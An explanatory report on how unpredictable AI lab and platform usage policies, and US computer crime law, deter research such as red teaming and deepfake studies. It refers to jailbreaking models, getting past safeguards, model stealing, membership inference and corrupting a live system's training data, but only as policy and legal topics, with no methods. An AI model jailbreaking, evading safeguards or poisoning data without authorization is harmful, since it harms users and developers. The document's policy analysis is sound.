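# How unpredictable platform and lab policies shape what researchers publish

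## The rules researchers work under and how they change

Platform and lab policies are the rules under which companies let outsiders use their websites, software and artificial intelligence (AI) models. A "lab" here is a company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, or Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The rules apply to every customer, but they most constrain people who study how these products fail or do harm. Some look for security flaws in software, some test whether an AI model will do things its developer trained it to refuse, and some study deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered images, audio or video that show a real person doing or saying something they did not. Most of this work requires using the company's product, and the company decides who may use it and for what.

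Some of these rules are strict, but researchers can plan around a strict rule if they know what it is and expect it to last. Planning becomes much harder when outsiders cannot tell what a rule covers, when it may change before the project ends, or when the company applies it unpredictably. A study can take more than a year to go from idea to publication, and the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) lists 14 entries between February 2021 and October 2026.

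### One project in five stages

A university researcher might want to find out how easily someone could get commercial AI models to produce fake speeches by politicians, as text, voice or video, and to publish the results along with a detector.

A company's acceptable use policy already matters when a researcher chooses a question. This policy, which may be part of the company's terms or a separate document, lists what people may not use the service for. In the version in force since November 20, 2026, OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". A safeguard is a filter or other measure a developer uses to block, weaken or reroute certain requests. OpenAI also forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". It may grant exceptions to specific partners, case by case, after weighing who they are, what they propose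 and how they would prevent harm, but it sets no deadline for an answer. A researcher who reads this before writing a grant proposal may well pick another question.

To open an account, a researcher accepts the terms of service, the contract that governs use of a website, platform or AI model. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual ChatGPT users from extracting its output with a program, so a study that needs thousands of answers has to use the API, which lets a researcher's script get data or model answers from a company's servers. API customers sign a different contract and must also follow OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which prevail where the two conflict. The *Service terms* forbid reproducing a person's voice with the company's voice-making tool, or a person's likeness with its image and video features, without express consent. This ban has no exception for fakes that could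 fool nobody, so a clearly labelled test video might comply with the usage policies and still break the service terms.

Some companies also run verified access programmes, which give vetted users a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions two, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences.

Researchers do this testing by red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave. With AI models they often use a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorization. If it suspects a violation, it may warn the user or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access. The researcher's work is good-faith research, meaning testing to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm, but a researcher's jailbreak prompt looks the same as a scammer's. Some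 companies offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers.

A researcher whose tests find a weakness looks for the company's vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how to report flaws, or for a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such reports. Each has a scope that lists the systems and kinds of flaw outsiders may test. In software security, one company's scope can affect what another company's rules allow. Anthropic lets people use Claude to hunt for vulnerabilities in systems they own, systems whose owner has authorized the work, and systems within the scope of an authorized bounty or disclosure policy. If another company drops a system from its bounty, a researcher who keeps testing that system with Claude may be breaking Anthropic's policy too, even though that policy has not changed.

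Publication has rules of its own. OpenAI requires its users to follow a separate Sharing & Publication Policy. Anthropic forbids anyone to train an AI model on Claude's outputs without its authorization, which is a problem for a researcher who meant to release a detector trained on them. And journal reviewers may ask to see the data. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, note that some social media platforms no longer let researchers share data for peer review. (LLMs are large language models, the kind behind chatbots.)

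### How far the rules differ between companies

Our researcher would want to run the same tests on several models, but two studies show that the rules for those models differ widely. In the older study, *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) compared the policies that 30 developers of large, general-purpose AI models had in April 2024. He listed every distinct use that any of the policies prohibited, 127 in all, and checked each policy against the list. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of these prohibitions, OpenAI's 46, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only 6. A policy with fewer of them is not necessarily looser, since all 30 developers also banned unlawful content in general terms. Still, when Anthropic's policy was compared with that of each other developer whose models Klyman listed on Amazon's cloud service, the two always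 agreed on fewer than 60% of the 127 points.

Klyman also thought that strict enforcement could keep researchers out. He reported that some developers of open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download and run without supervision) put no use restrictions on research models because these could deter red teaming.

Davidson and colleagues looked at fewer companies and asked more directly what the rules mean for research. In November 2025 they collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI (the maker of Grok, now operating as SpaceXSI). They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, and added any clauses from the other four companies that Anthropic's lacked. Then they sorted the clauses into 15 broad categories.

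| Company | Categories covered (of 15) | Categories with no specific terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 15 | none |
| OpenAI | 13 | critical infrastructure; sexually explicit content |
| Google | 10 | critical infrastructure; computer systems; weapons; privacy and identity; surveillance and criminal justice |
| DeepSeek | 8 | critical infrastructure; weapons; misinformation; democratic processes; surveillance and criminal justice; fraud; high-risk uses |
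| xAI | 7 | critical infrastructure; computer systems; weapons; harmful content such as bullying or self-harm; misinformation; democratic processes; surveillance and criminal justice; sexually explicit content |

The count favors Anthropic and OpenAI because its categories came from their own headings. A single clause was also enough to cover a category, and Google covers ten with only a few clauses in each. Davidson and colleagues also had trouble finding out which of Google's documents applied to its Gemini models, because the company had a general policy on generative AI, terms for the Gemini API and broader API terms.

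The gray areas they describe mostly affect security research and social science. OpenAI barred use for national security or intelligence purposes without its review and approval, and they found no direct link to a procedure for requesting it. They concluded that security researchers, especially those with military or intelligence funding, might have to avoid OpenAI's models. The rules would prohibit anyone from working on ways to get past a model's guardrails. OpenAI also forbade predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personal traits, which in their reading would rule out using its models to study online warning signs of violence.

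Rules on inference and deception cause problems for social scientists. Anthropic prohibited systems that infer a person's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI prohibited classifying individuals by their social behavior or personal traits. Much computational social science involves this kind of inference and classification. Psychologists sometimes let participants believe they are talking to a human, and three of the five companies had rules against this kind of impersonation. It was unclear whether any of them would make an exception for an experiment that a university ethics board had approved. Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would settle such cases.

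The study examined the text of the rules and included no interviews with researchers, so it can show where a careful reader gets stuck but not how many projects researchers dropped or redesigned as a result. It also describes the rules at one point in time, and within a year Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI had all issued new versions.

### How a company changes its terms

A company can make such changes alone. Developers write their acceptable use policies without input from users, as Klyman points out, and while a corporate customer may negotiate a more permissive licence, an individual cannot. The contract allows this because users agree in advance to later changes, as they do in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Most customers who dislike the new terms can switch to another chatbot, but a researcher whose study measures this particular model would have to give up the study.

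Companies differ in how they notify users of changes to their terms. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) require the company only to update the "Effective" date at the top of the page when it makes a material change, and anyone who keeps using the service has accepted the change. The version of October 27, 2026 labels that date "Last Updated" instead. OpenAI gives users outside Europe at least 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that "materially adversely impact" them. All other changes take effect as soon as OpenAI posts them, and OpenAI initially decides which changes require notice.

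European consumers get somewhat more notice. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that six AI services offered them in November 2025 and found that all six gave 30 days' notice of changes to the terms. But all six companies reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. This may matter more to someone measuring a model's behavior, since the model can change while the contract stays the same. An undated copy of OpenAI's contract for API customers goes a little further by requiring the company to email the customer when an update materially reduces what the service can do.

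The big companies have lately given proper warning of changes to their usage rules. OpenAI announced its latest revision on October 21, 2026, with 30 days' notice, and said the old version would apply until the new one took effect (*We're updating our Usage Policies*, 2026). Anthropic, which revises its policy every year, gave 35 days. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that Claude now does longer and more independent work, and that the company had caught state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms using it to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic says most of the changes clarify existing rules. Companies have a fair case for moving faster when they change a safeguard, because advance notice to researchers also gives attackers time to prepare.

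To know which rules applied on the day of an experiment, a researcher needs the old versions of the policies. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI all link to theirs, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) is still online, labeled as replaced by a newer version. Smaller services do this less reliably. In *The Governance of Intimacy*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied six platforms that offer romantic AI companions and found that only Grok gave access to earlier terms of service.

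Summaries of policy changes are a poor substitute for the old text. OpenAI's changelog entry for January 10, 2024 describes an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". That month, according to press reports that Klyman cites, OpenAI deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses.

### Four kinds of unpredictability

Vague wording is the most familiar kind of unpredictability. A careful reader cannot tell whether a planned test falls under the rule. Klyman gives the example of Meta's policy for Llama 2, which banned dangerous uses involving "heavy machinery" without defining the term, so Meta could plausibly have accused a robotics company of a violation for using the model to turn spoken instructions into robot commands. People who read terms for a living have trouble too. Pandit and colleagues had two people answer the same questions about each company's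 terms, and in nearly 30 cases their answers differed. Some of those differences will have been mistakes by the readers. Companies occasionally clarify their own rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* explained that its requirements for high-risk uses applied to output that reaches consumers and not to dealings between businesses. OpenAI's ban on facial recognition databases without the subjects' consent is strict by comparison, but it leaves little doubt about what it covers.

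Even a clear rule can change in the middle of a project. Researchers who know about a ban when they design a study can choose another approach, but a ban imposed in the tenth month can waste ten months of work. Davidson and colleagues point out that funders often tie a project to specific results, so the team may not be free to switch to something else. Rules can also loosen, as they did in November 2022 when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications.

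Enforcement is uneven when the same conduct gets one person suspended but not another. A company that suspended every account that ever sent a jailbreak prompt would be very strict but predictable. Outsiders can hardly check how evenly companies enforce their rules in practice. Klyman cites reports from 14 developers, of which 10 disclosed some general information about enforcement, 8 disclosed whether users could appeal and 7 whether the company gave reasons. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. None of the six companies in the study by Pandit and colleagues explained which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. This secrecy leaves researchers with no record of past cases from which to estimate their risk, though it does not prove that the companies treat users unequally.

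The last kind is enforcement that the user is not told about. Users can see a refusal or a suspended account, but Pandit and colleagues found that Claude's terms alone also allowed the service to be degraded, without explaining what that involved. Anthropic's current policy allows it to throttle or limit access on suspicion and does not promise to inform the user. When the company blocks a request openly, the researcher can record the refusal and carry on. If the answers get worse without notice, the researcher may mistake a restriction on the account for a limit of the model, and publish it as one.

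## How an uncertain rule deters research that the rule allows

Researchers working under uncertain rules must spend most of a study's time and money before they know how the company will treat the result, so some will decide that a permitted study is too risky. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful or permitted activity because they fear punishment or loss. A small model of the decision shows how much risk is enough to deter a researcher.

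### When a project is worth starting

Suppose a researcher first spends c on a project and later gains b by publishing it. There is a probability q that the company changes the rule, or reads it against the work, before publication. Vague wording, mid-project changes and uneven enforcement all raise q, and so does unannounced throttling if it spoils the results. When trouble comes, the researcher loses the gain b and suffers a further loss L, such as a ban or a lawsuit. The project's expected value is

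(1 − q)b − qL − c

and this is above zero only when

q < (b − c) / (b + L).

If b = 10, c = 4 and L = 20, the threshold is 6/30, or 0.2. A researcher who puts the chance of trouble at one in four will not start, even though, by that estimate, the company would have allowed the work three times out of four. Companies publish so little about enforcement that researchers can only guess q, and an overly pessimistic guess stops a project just as a real danger would.

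The threshold depends heavily on L. If the researcher risked nothing worse than an unpublishable study, L would be zero and the threshold 0.6. A doctoral student who needs the same account for the rest of a thesis might have an L of 50, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. A scammer who can open a new account in minutes has an L close to zero, so an unpredictable rule will deter the student long before it deters the scammer, unless the scammer also fears the police.

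Most researchers have an alternative, such as running the same tests on an open-weight model, which needs no company's permission. That study would be less informative about the products most people use, so suppose its net value is 3. The original project's net value is 6 − 30q, which falls below 3 once q passes 0.1. When q is between 0.1 and 0.2, the original study is still worth doing, but the researcher does the safer one instead and still publishes a paper.

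### A strict rule compared with an uncertain one

Suppose a strict rule forbids 30 of 100 projects of this type, and everyone knows in advance which 30. The other 70 go ahead and yield 6 each, or 420 in total. Under a more lenient rule, the company would act against only 25 of the 100, but nobody can tell which. Each researcher then faces q = 0.25 and an expected value of −1.5, so none of the 100 projects starts. If researchers can do the open-weight study instead, the totals are 510 under the strict rule and 300 under the lenient one.

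The comparison exaggerates the contrast because it treats all the projects as alike. A study with b = 16 has a threshold of one in three and would still go ahead under the uncertain rule, while the strict rule might forbid it. An uncertain rule tends not to deter the most valuable projects or the researchers with the least to lose. Even so, large companies seem to prefer clarity when they have to comply themselves. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that sophisticated corporations will accept less favorable rules as long as the rules are clear. Their explanation is that a firm that has already chosen its best level of compliance gains very little by adjusting it when the rule gets vaguer, whereas the higher chance of a regulator's disapproval hurts it directly.

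### Too much caution and too little

Researchers can also go ahead but do the study more timidly, with fewer prompts or milder ones. Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, are the usual reference for the finding that an uncertain legal standard can make people too careful or not careful enough. The mathematics is already in a working paper from the year before. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, imagine someone choosing a level of risk x, which brings a private benefit B(x) and does harm H(x) to others. A court will set a limit, but the person learns where only after choosing. F(x) is the probability that the limit turns out to lie below x, in which case the person pays for the whole harm. The person's expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)H(x). At the level of risk that would be best for society, x*, the payoff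 from taking slightly more risk is

(1 − F(x*)) · H′(x*) − F′(x*) · H(x*)

where the dashes mark rates of change. The first product is the temptation to be careless, since the person may escape liability and leave others with the extra harm. The part after the minus sign is the pull toward caution, because each step back lowers the chance of having to pay anything at all. Either can be larger.

Calfee and Craswell show that a court's mistakes can change behavior even when they are as often lenient as harsh. In their worked example, these mistakes usually make people too cautious, and make them not cautious enough only when the best level of risk is close to zero. People become too cautious because the penalty jumps at the limit from nothing to the whole harm. If violators paid only for the harm beyond the limit, uncertainty would never make them too cautious. Risk aversion makes people even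 more cautious.

An account ban imposes its full penalty as soon as a researcher crosses the limit. Suppose a company suspends accounts for "excessive" automated testing, and a researcher thinks the limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 500 and 1,500 prompts a day. Each additional 100 prompts adds 1 unit of value to the study, and a suspension would take away 20. Going from 500 to 600 raises the risk of suspension by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 2 for a gain of 1, so the researcher stops at 500. But if the company catches only one violator in ten, the expected loss from the same step is 0.2, and the researcher will go to 1,500 and beyond, since prompts past that point add no risk. The same vague rule can make a conscientious tester too cautious and fail to restrain one who expects to escape notice. A company can make the jump in penalty smaller by warning people before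 it suspends them.

### Fear of a mistaken judgment

The standard legal account of the chilling effect also treats people as calculating. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, began from the fact that courts make mistakes. Even people who know that their conduct is lawful have to consider that a court might decide otherwise, and that defending themselves would cost money even if they won. He distinguished this effect from the deterrence of unlawful conduct, which is the purpose of a law. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly in 1964, when it found that under Alabama's libel law, critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" because they doubted that they could prove a true statement in court or feared the expense.

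Schauer's reasoning about governments and free speech also applies to a company's terms. In one respect the researcher's position is worse, because the company writes the rule, judges whether someone broke it and imposes the penalty, all without a trial. But a suspension is usually milder than a libel judgment, so the loss may be smaller even where a penalty is more likely.

### Calculation or conformity

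Law professor Jonathon Penney agrees with Schauer that uncertainty chills people but disagrees about how. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he points out that people often do not know the law and seldom weigh risks and benefits as Schauer's theory requires. Research on criminal punishment has found that it has a modest to negligible deterrent effect. Penney thinks people who are unsure what is allowed look at what others do or approve of, and then conform.

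He draws on decades of psychology research. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved, though it had not moved. Their answers varied when they were alone and converged when they answered aloud in groups of three. When Sherif tested them alone again, they kept to the group's answer. Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel later found that the more ambiguous a law is, the more people rely on social norms in deciding whether to comply. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, had already used social psychology to explain how surveillance affects speech.

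The two accounts imply different advice for a company that wants researchers back. If researchers calculate, a believable promise that lowers q or L should be enough. If they conform, they will watch their supervisors and colleagues, so one well-known suspension could scare off a whole field without changing the odds, and researchers might ignore an alarming clause because everyone else does. Penney stresses that conformity also affects what people produce. A researcher may move to a topic that colleagues consider respectable, which from outside looks the same as the switch to a safer project in the model.

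Much of the evidence against deterrence comes from studies of offenders and the general public. Professional AI testers, who can consult an ethics board and perhaps a university lawyer, are more likely to have read the rule and thought about the penalty. Penney accepts that deterrence plays a role when enforcement is aimed at a particular person. For a researcher who has just received a warning from a company, deterrence theory and Penney's account predict much the same behavior.

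### Penney's evidence

Penney's best-known test, *Chilling Effects* (2016), examined whether people avoided sensitive Wikipedia articles after June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's disclosures about online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. He used a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security monitors on social media to pick 48 articles, on subjects such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". A separate survey confirmed that people regarded these subjects as sensitive. The articles drew nearly 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014, and average monthly views were 19.5% lower after June 2013 than before.

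To separate a sudden drop from a gradual decline, Penney fitted one trend to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas as an outlier. The remaining 47 lost 693,617 views in June 2013, about a quarter, and their traffic, which had been growing by 41,421 views a month, began to shrink. (He puts the decline at 67,513 views a month. His table gives that number as the change in the trend, which would make the decline about 26,000.)

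A fall like this could have other causes, such as interest in terrorism fading after a surge of news coverage. Penney therefore ran the same analysis on three other groups of articles, and none showed a significant drop.

| Group of articles | Estimated change in views, June 2013 | Significant? | Did the trend model fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | −693,617 | yes | yes |
| 25 on security | −24,638 | no | no |
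| 34 on infrastructure | −12,721 | no | yes |
| 26 most popular | −1,716,643 | no | no |

The model did not fit two of the three comparison groups, so the infrastructure articles are the only sound comparison. The estimated drop for the most popular articles is larger than the drop for the terrorism articles, but it is far too noisy to rely on.

Other data support Penney's finding but show a much smaller effect. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches for terms likely to get users in trouble with the government fell by roughly 4% across 41 countries after the disclosures.

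Penney argues that the Wikipedia result counts against Schauer, because reading an encyclopedia is legal and the press had reported no arrests for it. The result does not settle the matter, because most people have little to gain from an article on dirty bombs, and when b is barely above c the model's threshold is close to zero. Even a slight worry about ending up on a watchlist would then keep a calculating reader away.

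In his other main study, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, Penney (2017) asked more than 1,200 people how they would change their behavior online in hypothetical situations (the 2022 article gives the number as "over twelve thousand", which looks like a slip). A vague new law on online speech deterred them least. Surveillance by the government or an internet company had more effect, and a legal threat addressed to them personally had the most. Some respondents also became more cautious when the threat went to someone in their social network. This may matter more in a small research field, where people hear quickly about a colleague's suspension, than among the general public.

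Penney used these answers to draw a "chilling effects curve", on which the effect grows as the threat becomes more personal. The order of the scenarios is informative, but the curve adds nothing to it, because Penney assigned the scenarios to three levels of personalization himself and fitted a quadratic, which can pass through any three averages exactly. Respondents were also predicting their own behavior, which people can do badly.

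In Penney's survey, women and younger people were more likely to hold back and less likely to defend themselves. Levy's reply to Penney, *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, discusses this inequality. In the model it would appear as differences in L, since a student and a tenured professor risk different things under the same rule.

Penney reports that the legal scholar David Sklansky found little empirical support for the idea that surveillance chills people's behavior, and that Moritz Büchi and colleagues called the studies "scarce and scattered" in a review. The effects of company practices were especially under-researched. Penney himself did not examine whether scientists drop studies because of a company's terms.

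### Why a chill is hard to measure

A researcher who reads the terms and chooses another topic leaves no record to count. Formal records also miss some direct encounters with the rules. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (Townend, 2014) reports two surveys of digital and online journalists, most of whose encounters with defamation and privacy law took place outside the courts. A list of lawsuits or terminated accounts would also leave out informal warnings.

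Surveys can at least cover work that nobody began, and the reasons. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organization PEN American Center, which Penney cites, 28% of writers said they had curtailed or avoided certain online activities for fear of surveillance. But surveys can overstate the effect of a rule, because people who feel strongly are more likely to reply and some may blame the rule for a project that had stalled anyway. They can also understate it, because people who have left the field do not get the questionnaire. And if the rule is vague, respondents cannot say whether the study they gave up was allowed, so their answers mix chilled research with research that the company meant to stop.

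Cancelled projects are more solid evidence, especially when documented by a date, a plan and an email from the company, but counting them can be badly misleading. In the model, once a researcher has spent c, it no longer affects the decision whether to continue. If there is no safer project to switch to, continuing is worthwhile as long as q is below b/(b + L), or one in three. If q jumps to 0.25, nobody starts a new project, but existing ones continue, so the count of cancellations stays at zero. Researchers who fear a company also have reason not to disclose that they cancelled a project because of it.

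Publication counts are easy to collect and cover everyone, but they lag behind rule changes, because papers that appear in the months after a change mostly come from projects begun before it. A fast-growing field can lose a third of its planned studies and still publish more every year. Total counts also don't show whether researchers have switched to a different AI model. At q = 0.15, every researcher in the model who can switch to an open-weight model does so, and the number of papers stays the same. Counting papers by the AI model they tested is better, though a decline may then just mean that researchers have lost interest in an old product.

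Before-and-after comparisons, like the Wikipedia study, come closest to showing cause. They need a clear date, plenty of observations and a comparison group that the change did not affect. A rule that was vague from the start has no such date. Substitution can also spoil the comparison group. Suppose that researchers publish 100 studies of a company's model and 100 of open-weight models each year, and that a new rule leads them to switch 40 studies from the company's model to open-weight models. The counts become 60 and 140. The gap of 80 suggests a loss twice as large as the number of studies that moved, although the total is still 200. Penney mentions that use of the search engine DuckDuckGo, which collects less data about its users, rose after the Snowden disclosures. A count of Google searches alone would have made some of those people look as if they had stopped searching.

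None of these methods separates the effect of unpredictability from that of strictness unless the study is designed to do so. When a company clearly bans a kind of test and the papers stop, researchers may simply be obeying. Isolating the effect of uncertainty would require comparing a clear rule with a vague or changeable one of similar severity, and companies do not design their policies to allow that comparison. The files of funders and ethics boards could help because they list studies that researchers planned but did not carry out. But they would miss a student who read the terms and chose a different thesis topic before submitting a proposal.

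## United States computer crime and copyright law

In the model above, a larger loss L means a smaller risk can stop a project, and in the United States L can include prison. Two federal laws matter most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) is the main law against hacking, and for years prosecutors and companies could argue that it made breaking a website's terms a crime. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) forbids bypassing the digital locks on copyrighted works, which include almost all software.

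### How a breach of terms came to look like a crime

The CFAA's broadest offence applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. The first phrase describes an outsider who breaks in, and the second describes an insider who goes beyond the access they have. Congress never defined "authorization", but it defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". In practice, every computer connected to the internet is a protected computer, and anyone who loads a web page obtains information from one.

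Website owners use their terms of service to set conditions on who may use their sites. A researcher who signs up under an invented name on a site that requires real ones has broken a condition. A prosecutor could argue that the owner's permission therefore never covered the researcher, and that every page the researcher opened came from a computer accessed without authorization. A prosecutor could make this argument even if the researcher never guessed a password or got around a technical barrier.

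Prosecutors used the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *United States v. Drew*. Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, had helped set up a MySpace profile for a fictional boy, in breach of the site's terms, and a 13-year-old girl killed herself after receiving cruel messages from the account. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanor unauthorized access, but Judge George Wu threw out the verdict in 2009. He accepted that deliberately breaching a site's terms could make access unauthorized. But he held that the law would be unconstitutionally vague if that were enough for a conviction, because ordinary people do not expect breaking a contract to be a crime and the police would have no standard for choosing among countless violators. He added that the website's owner would in effect define the crime and could change the definition with little notice.

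The same worry came up in the case of David Nosal, who had left an executive search firm and persuaded former colleagues to download material from its confidential database, which they were allowed to use for work. In 2012 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Act punishes people for getting information that is off-limits to them, but not for misusing information they are allowed to see. The judges pointed out that website owners can change their terms at any time, so the government's reading would let them turn legal conduct into a crime without a vote in Congress. In 2016 the same court upheld Nosal's conviction on other charges, for access "without authorization", because his associates had also borrowed a current employee's login after the firm withdrew their own. Researchers who borrow a colleague's account after a company has closed theirs may be taking a similar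 risk.

Other appeals courts read the Act differently. In 2010 the court covering Georgia, Florida and Alabama upheld the conviction of a Social Security employee who had looked up people he knew in a government database. In 2015 the court covering New York overturned the conviction of a police officer who had done much the same.

This split mattered to people who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, a field called adversarial machine learning. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Kendra Albert examined common attacks under the competing readings of the Act. These included model stealing, which means copying a model by training another on its answers, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. They concluded that the same attack could break the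 law in one part of the country and not in another. They expected the Supreme Court to choose the narrow reading, and argued that this would make AI systems more secure in the long run. Their paper describes the legal risk to researchers but doesn't measure how many avoided the work because of it.

### Researchers who sued, and *Van Buren*

In 2016, without waiting to be prosecuted, a group of academics led by Christian Sandvig challenged the Act in court with support from the American Civil Liberties Union. Two of them, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson of Northeastern University, wanted to test whether hiring websites discriminate by race or sex. They planned to create profiles of fictitious job seekers and compare how the sites ranked them, which the sites' terms forbade. The publisher of the news site The Intercept joined the suit. The Intercept reported in *Justice Department Releases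 Guidelines on Controversial Anti-Hacking Law* (2016) that the case led the Justice Department to publish the charging guidelines it had given its prosecutors two years earlier. Until then, researchers could not use those guidelines to estimate their risk of prosecution.

Judge John Bates decided the case, by then called *Sandvig v. Barr*, in March 2020. He held that breaking the terms of a consumer website is not in itself a crime under the CFAA, so the planned study was legal. He therefore did not rule on whether a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of speech. The researchers had waited almost four years for the decision, which came from a trial court and did not bind judges elsewhere.

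The Supreme Court settled much of the disagreement in June 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was allowed to use for his job. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. A person exceeds authorized access only by entering parts of a computer that are closed to them, such as files, folders or databases, whatever their motive. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down for each user.

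In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the court left open whether only technical limits, such as a password, can close off part of a computer, or whether a contract can do so too. Most of the clauses that worry AI researchers restrict what an account holder does with the service, for example by banning automated queries or attempts to get round a safeguard. After *Van Buren*, breaking those clauses looks like poor grounds for a criminal charge. But a clause that bars a whole group of people from a service, such as anyone testing it for flaws, is closer to a limit on who may access it. If courts treated it that way, prosecutors could again make something like the argument in *Drew*.

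### The 2022 charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors, sets three conditions for such research:

- the researcher accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability;
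- the researcher works in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public;
- the researcher uses the resulting information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of that class of devices or services, or of their users.

Someone who looks for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify as a good-faith security researcher. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the head of the US Copyright Office, who had recommended it in 2021 for an exemption from the DMCA, so the two areas of law define it the same way.

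Federal prosecutors also gave up most of the prosecutions that *Van Buren* had left possible. They will not charge someone with exceeding authorized access unless code or configuration divides the computer into separate areas, and they will not do so merely because someone broke the terms of a website that lets the public register. The manual lists fictional accounts on "hiring, housing, or rental websites" among the conduct that the department will not charge. This protects audits like Mislove and Wilson's, which the definition of security research would not have covered because a discriminatory ranking is not a security flaw.

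A company can weaken this protection by revoking someone's permission in writing. If the message is clear and the person receives and understands it, the department will treat any later access as unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit had already accepted a similar argument in a 2016 civil case, holding that a firm violated the Act by continuing to collect data from Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter. Good-faith security research would remain a reason not to prosecute even after a letter, but a researcher studying bias or misinformation might not have that protection.

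The policy also creates no right that a defendant can enforce in court, and a later attorney general could replace it, as the department replaced its 2014 policy in 2022. Because federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, a new administration could in principle prosecute researchers for work they did while relying on the 2022 policy.

The Justice Department's policy on charging under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) does not affect private lawsuits. A company can sue under the CFAA if it has lost at least $5,000 within a year, though *Van Buren* made such suits somewhat harder by tying the loss to technological harm. The law firm Jenner & Block concluded in Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that researchers could not treat the policy as an assurance against liability. Researchers can also face contract claims.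 In 2022 an appeals court found that hiQ, a firm that collected public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not violated the CFAA, but later that year a trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

State prosecutors can bring charges under their states' own computer crime laws. In October 2021 Josh Renaud, a journalist at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in its pages' source code. He told the state and held his story until officials had taken the pages down. The governor called him a hacker and asked a county prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, so for about four months Renaud did not know whether he would be prosecuted for something any visitor to the site could have done with a web browser.

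Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the policy but thought it did too little. *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (Dissent, 2022) reported that he called the Act "notoriously vague" and drew attention to the word "solely". Researchers usually want a paper, a conference talk or a bounty as well as a fix, and the definition does not make clear how far a prosecutor would tolerate these other motives.

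In May 2026 the manual still contained the 2022 text. It remains doubtful how well that text fits AI research, because the definition covers only a "security flaw or vulnerability". A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data has plainly found one, but this is less clear if the tester shows that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice or ranks job applicants by race. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, told CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for further guidance, and without it the company drew up a legal safe harbor that AI developers can choose to adopt.

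The gap matters less for researchers who only type prompts into accounts they are entitled to use. They need the exception for good-faith research only if their access was unauthorized, and after *Van Buren* it probably was not. The gap matters more for tests that go through someone else's account or continue after a ban. The CFAA has a separate offence for causing damage on purpose, which *Van Buren* did not narrow. Research that corrupts the data a live AI system learns from might fall under it.

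### The evidence of fear

The most widely cited figures come from a 2016 survey of about 400 security researchers by a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Of the researchers, 92% said they generally took part in coordinated disclosure, which means telling the company about a flaw and giving it time to respond before publishing. But 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company this way. Only 15% expected to be paid.

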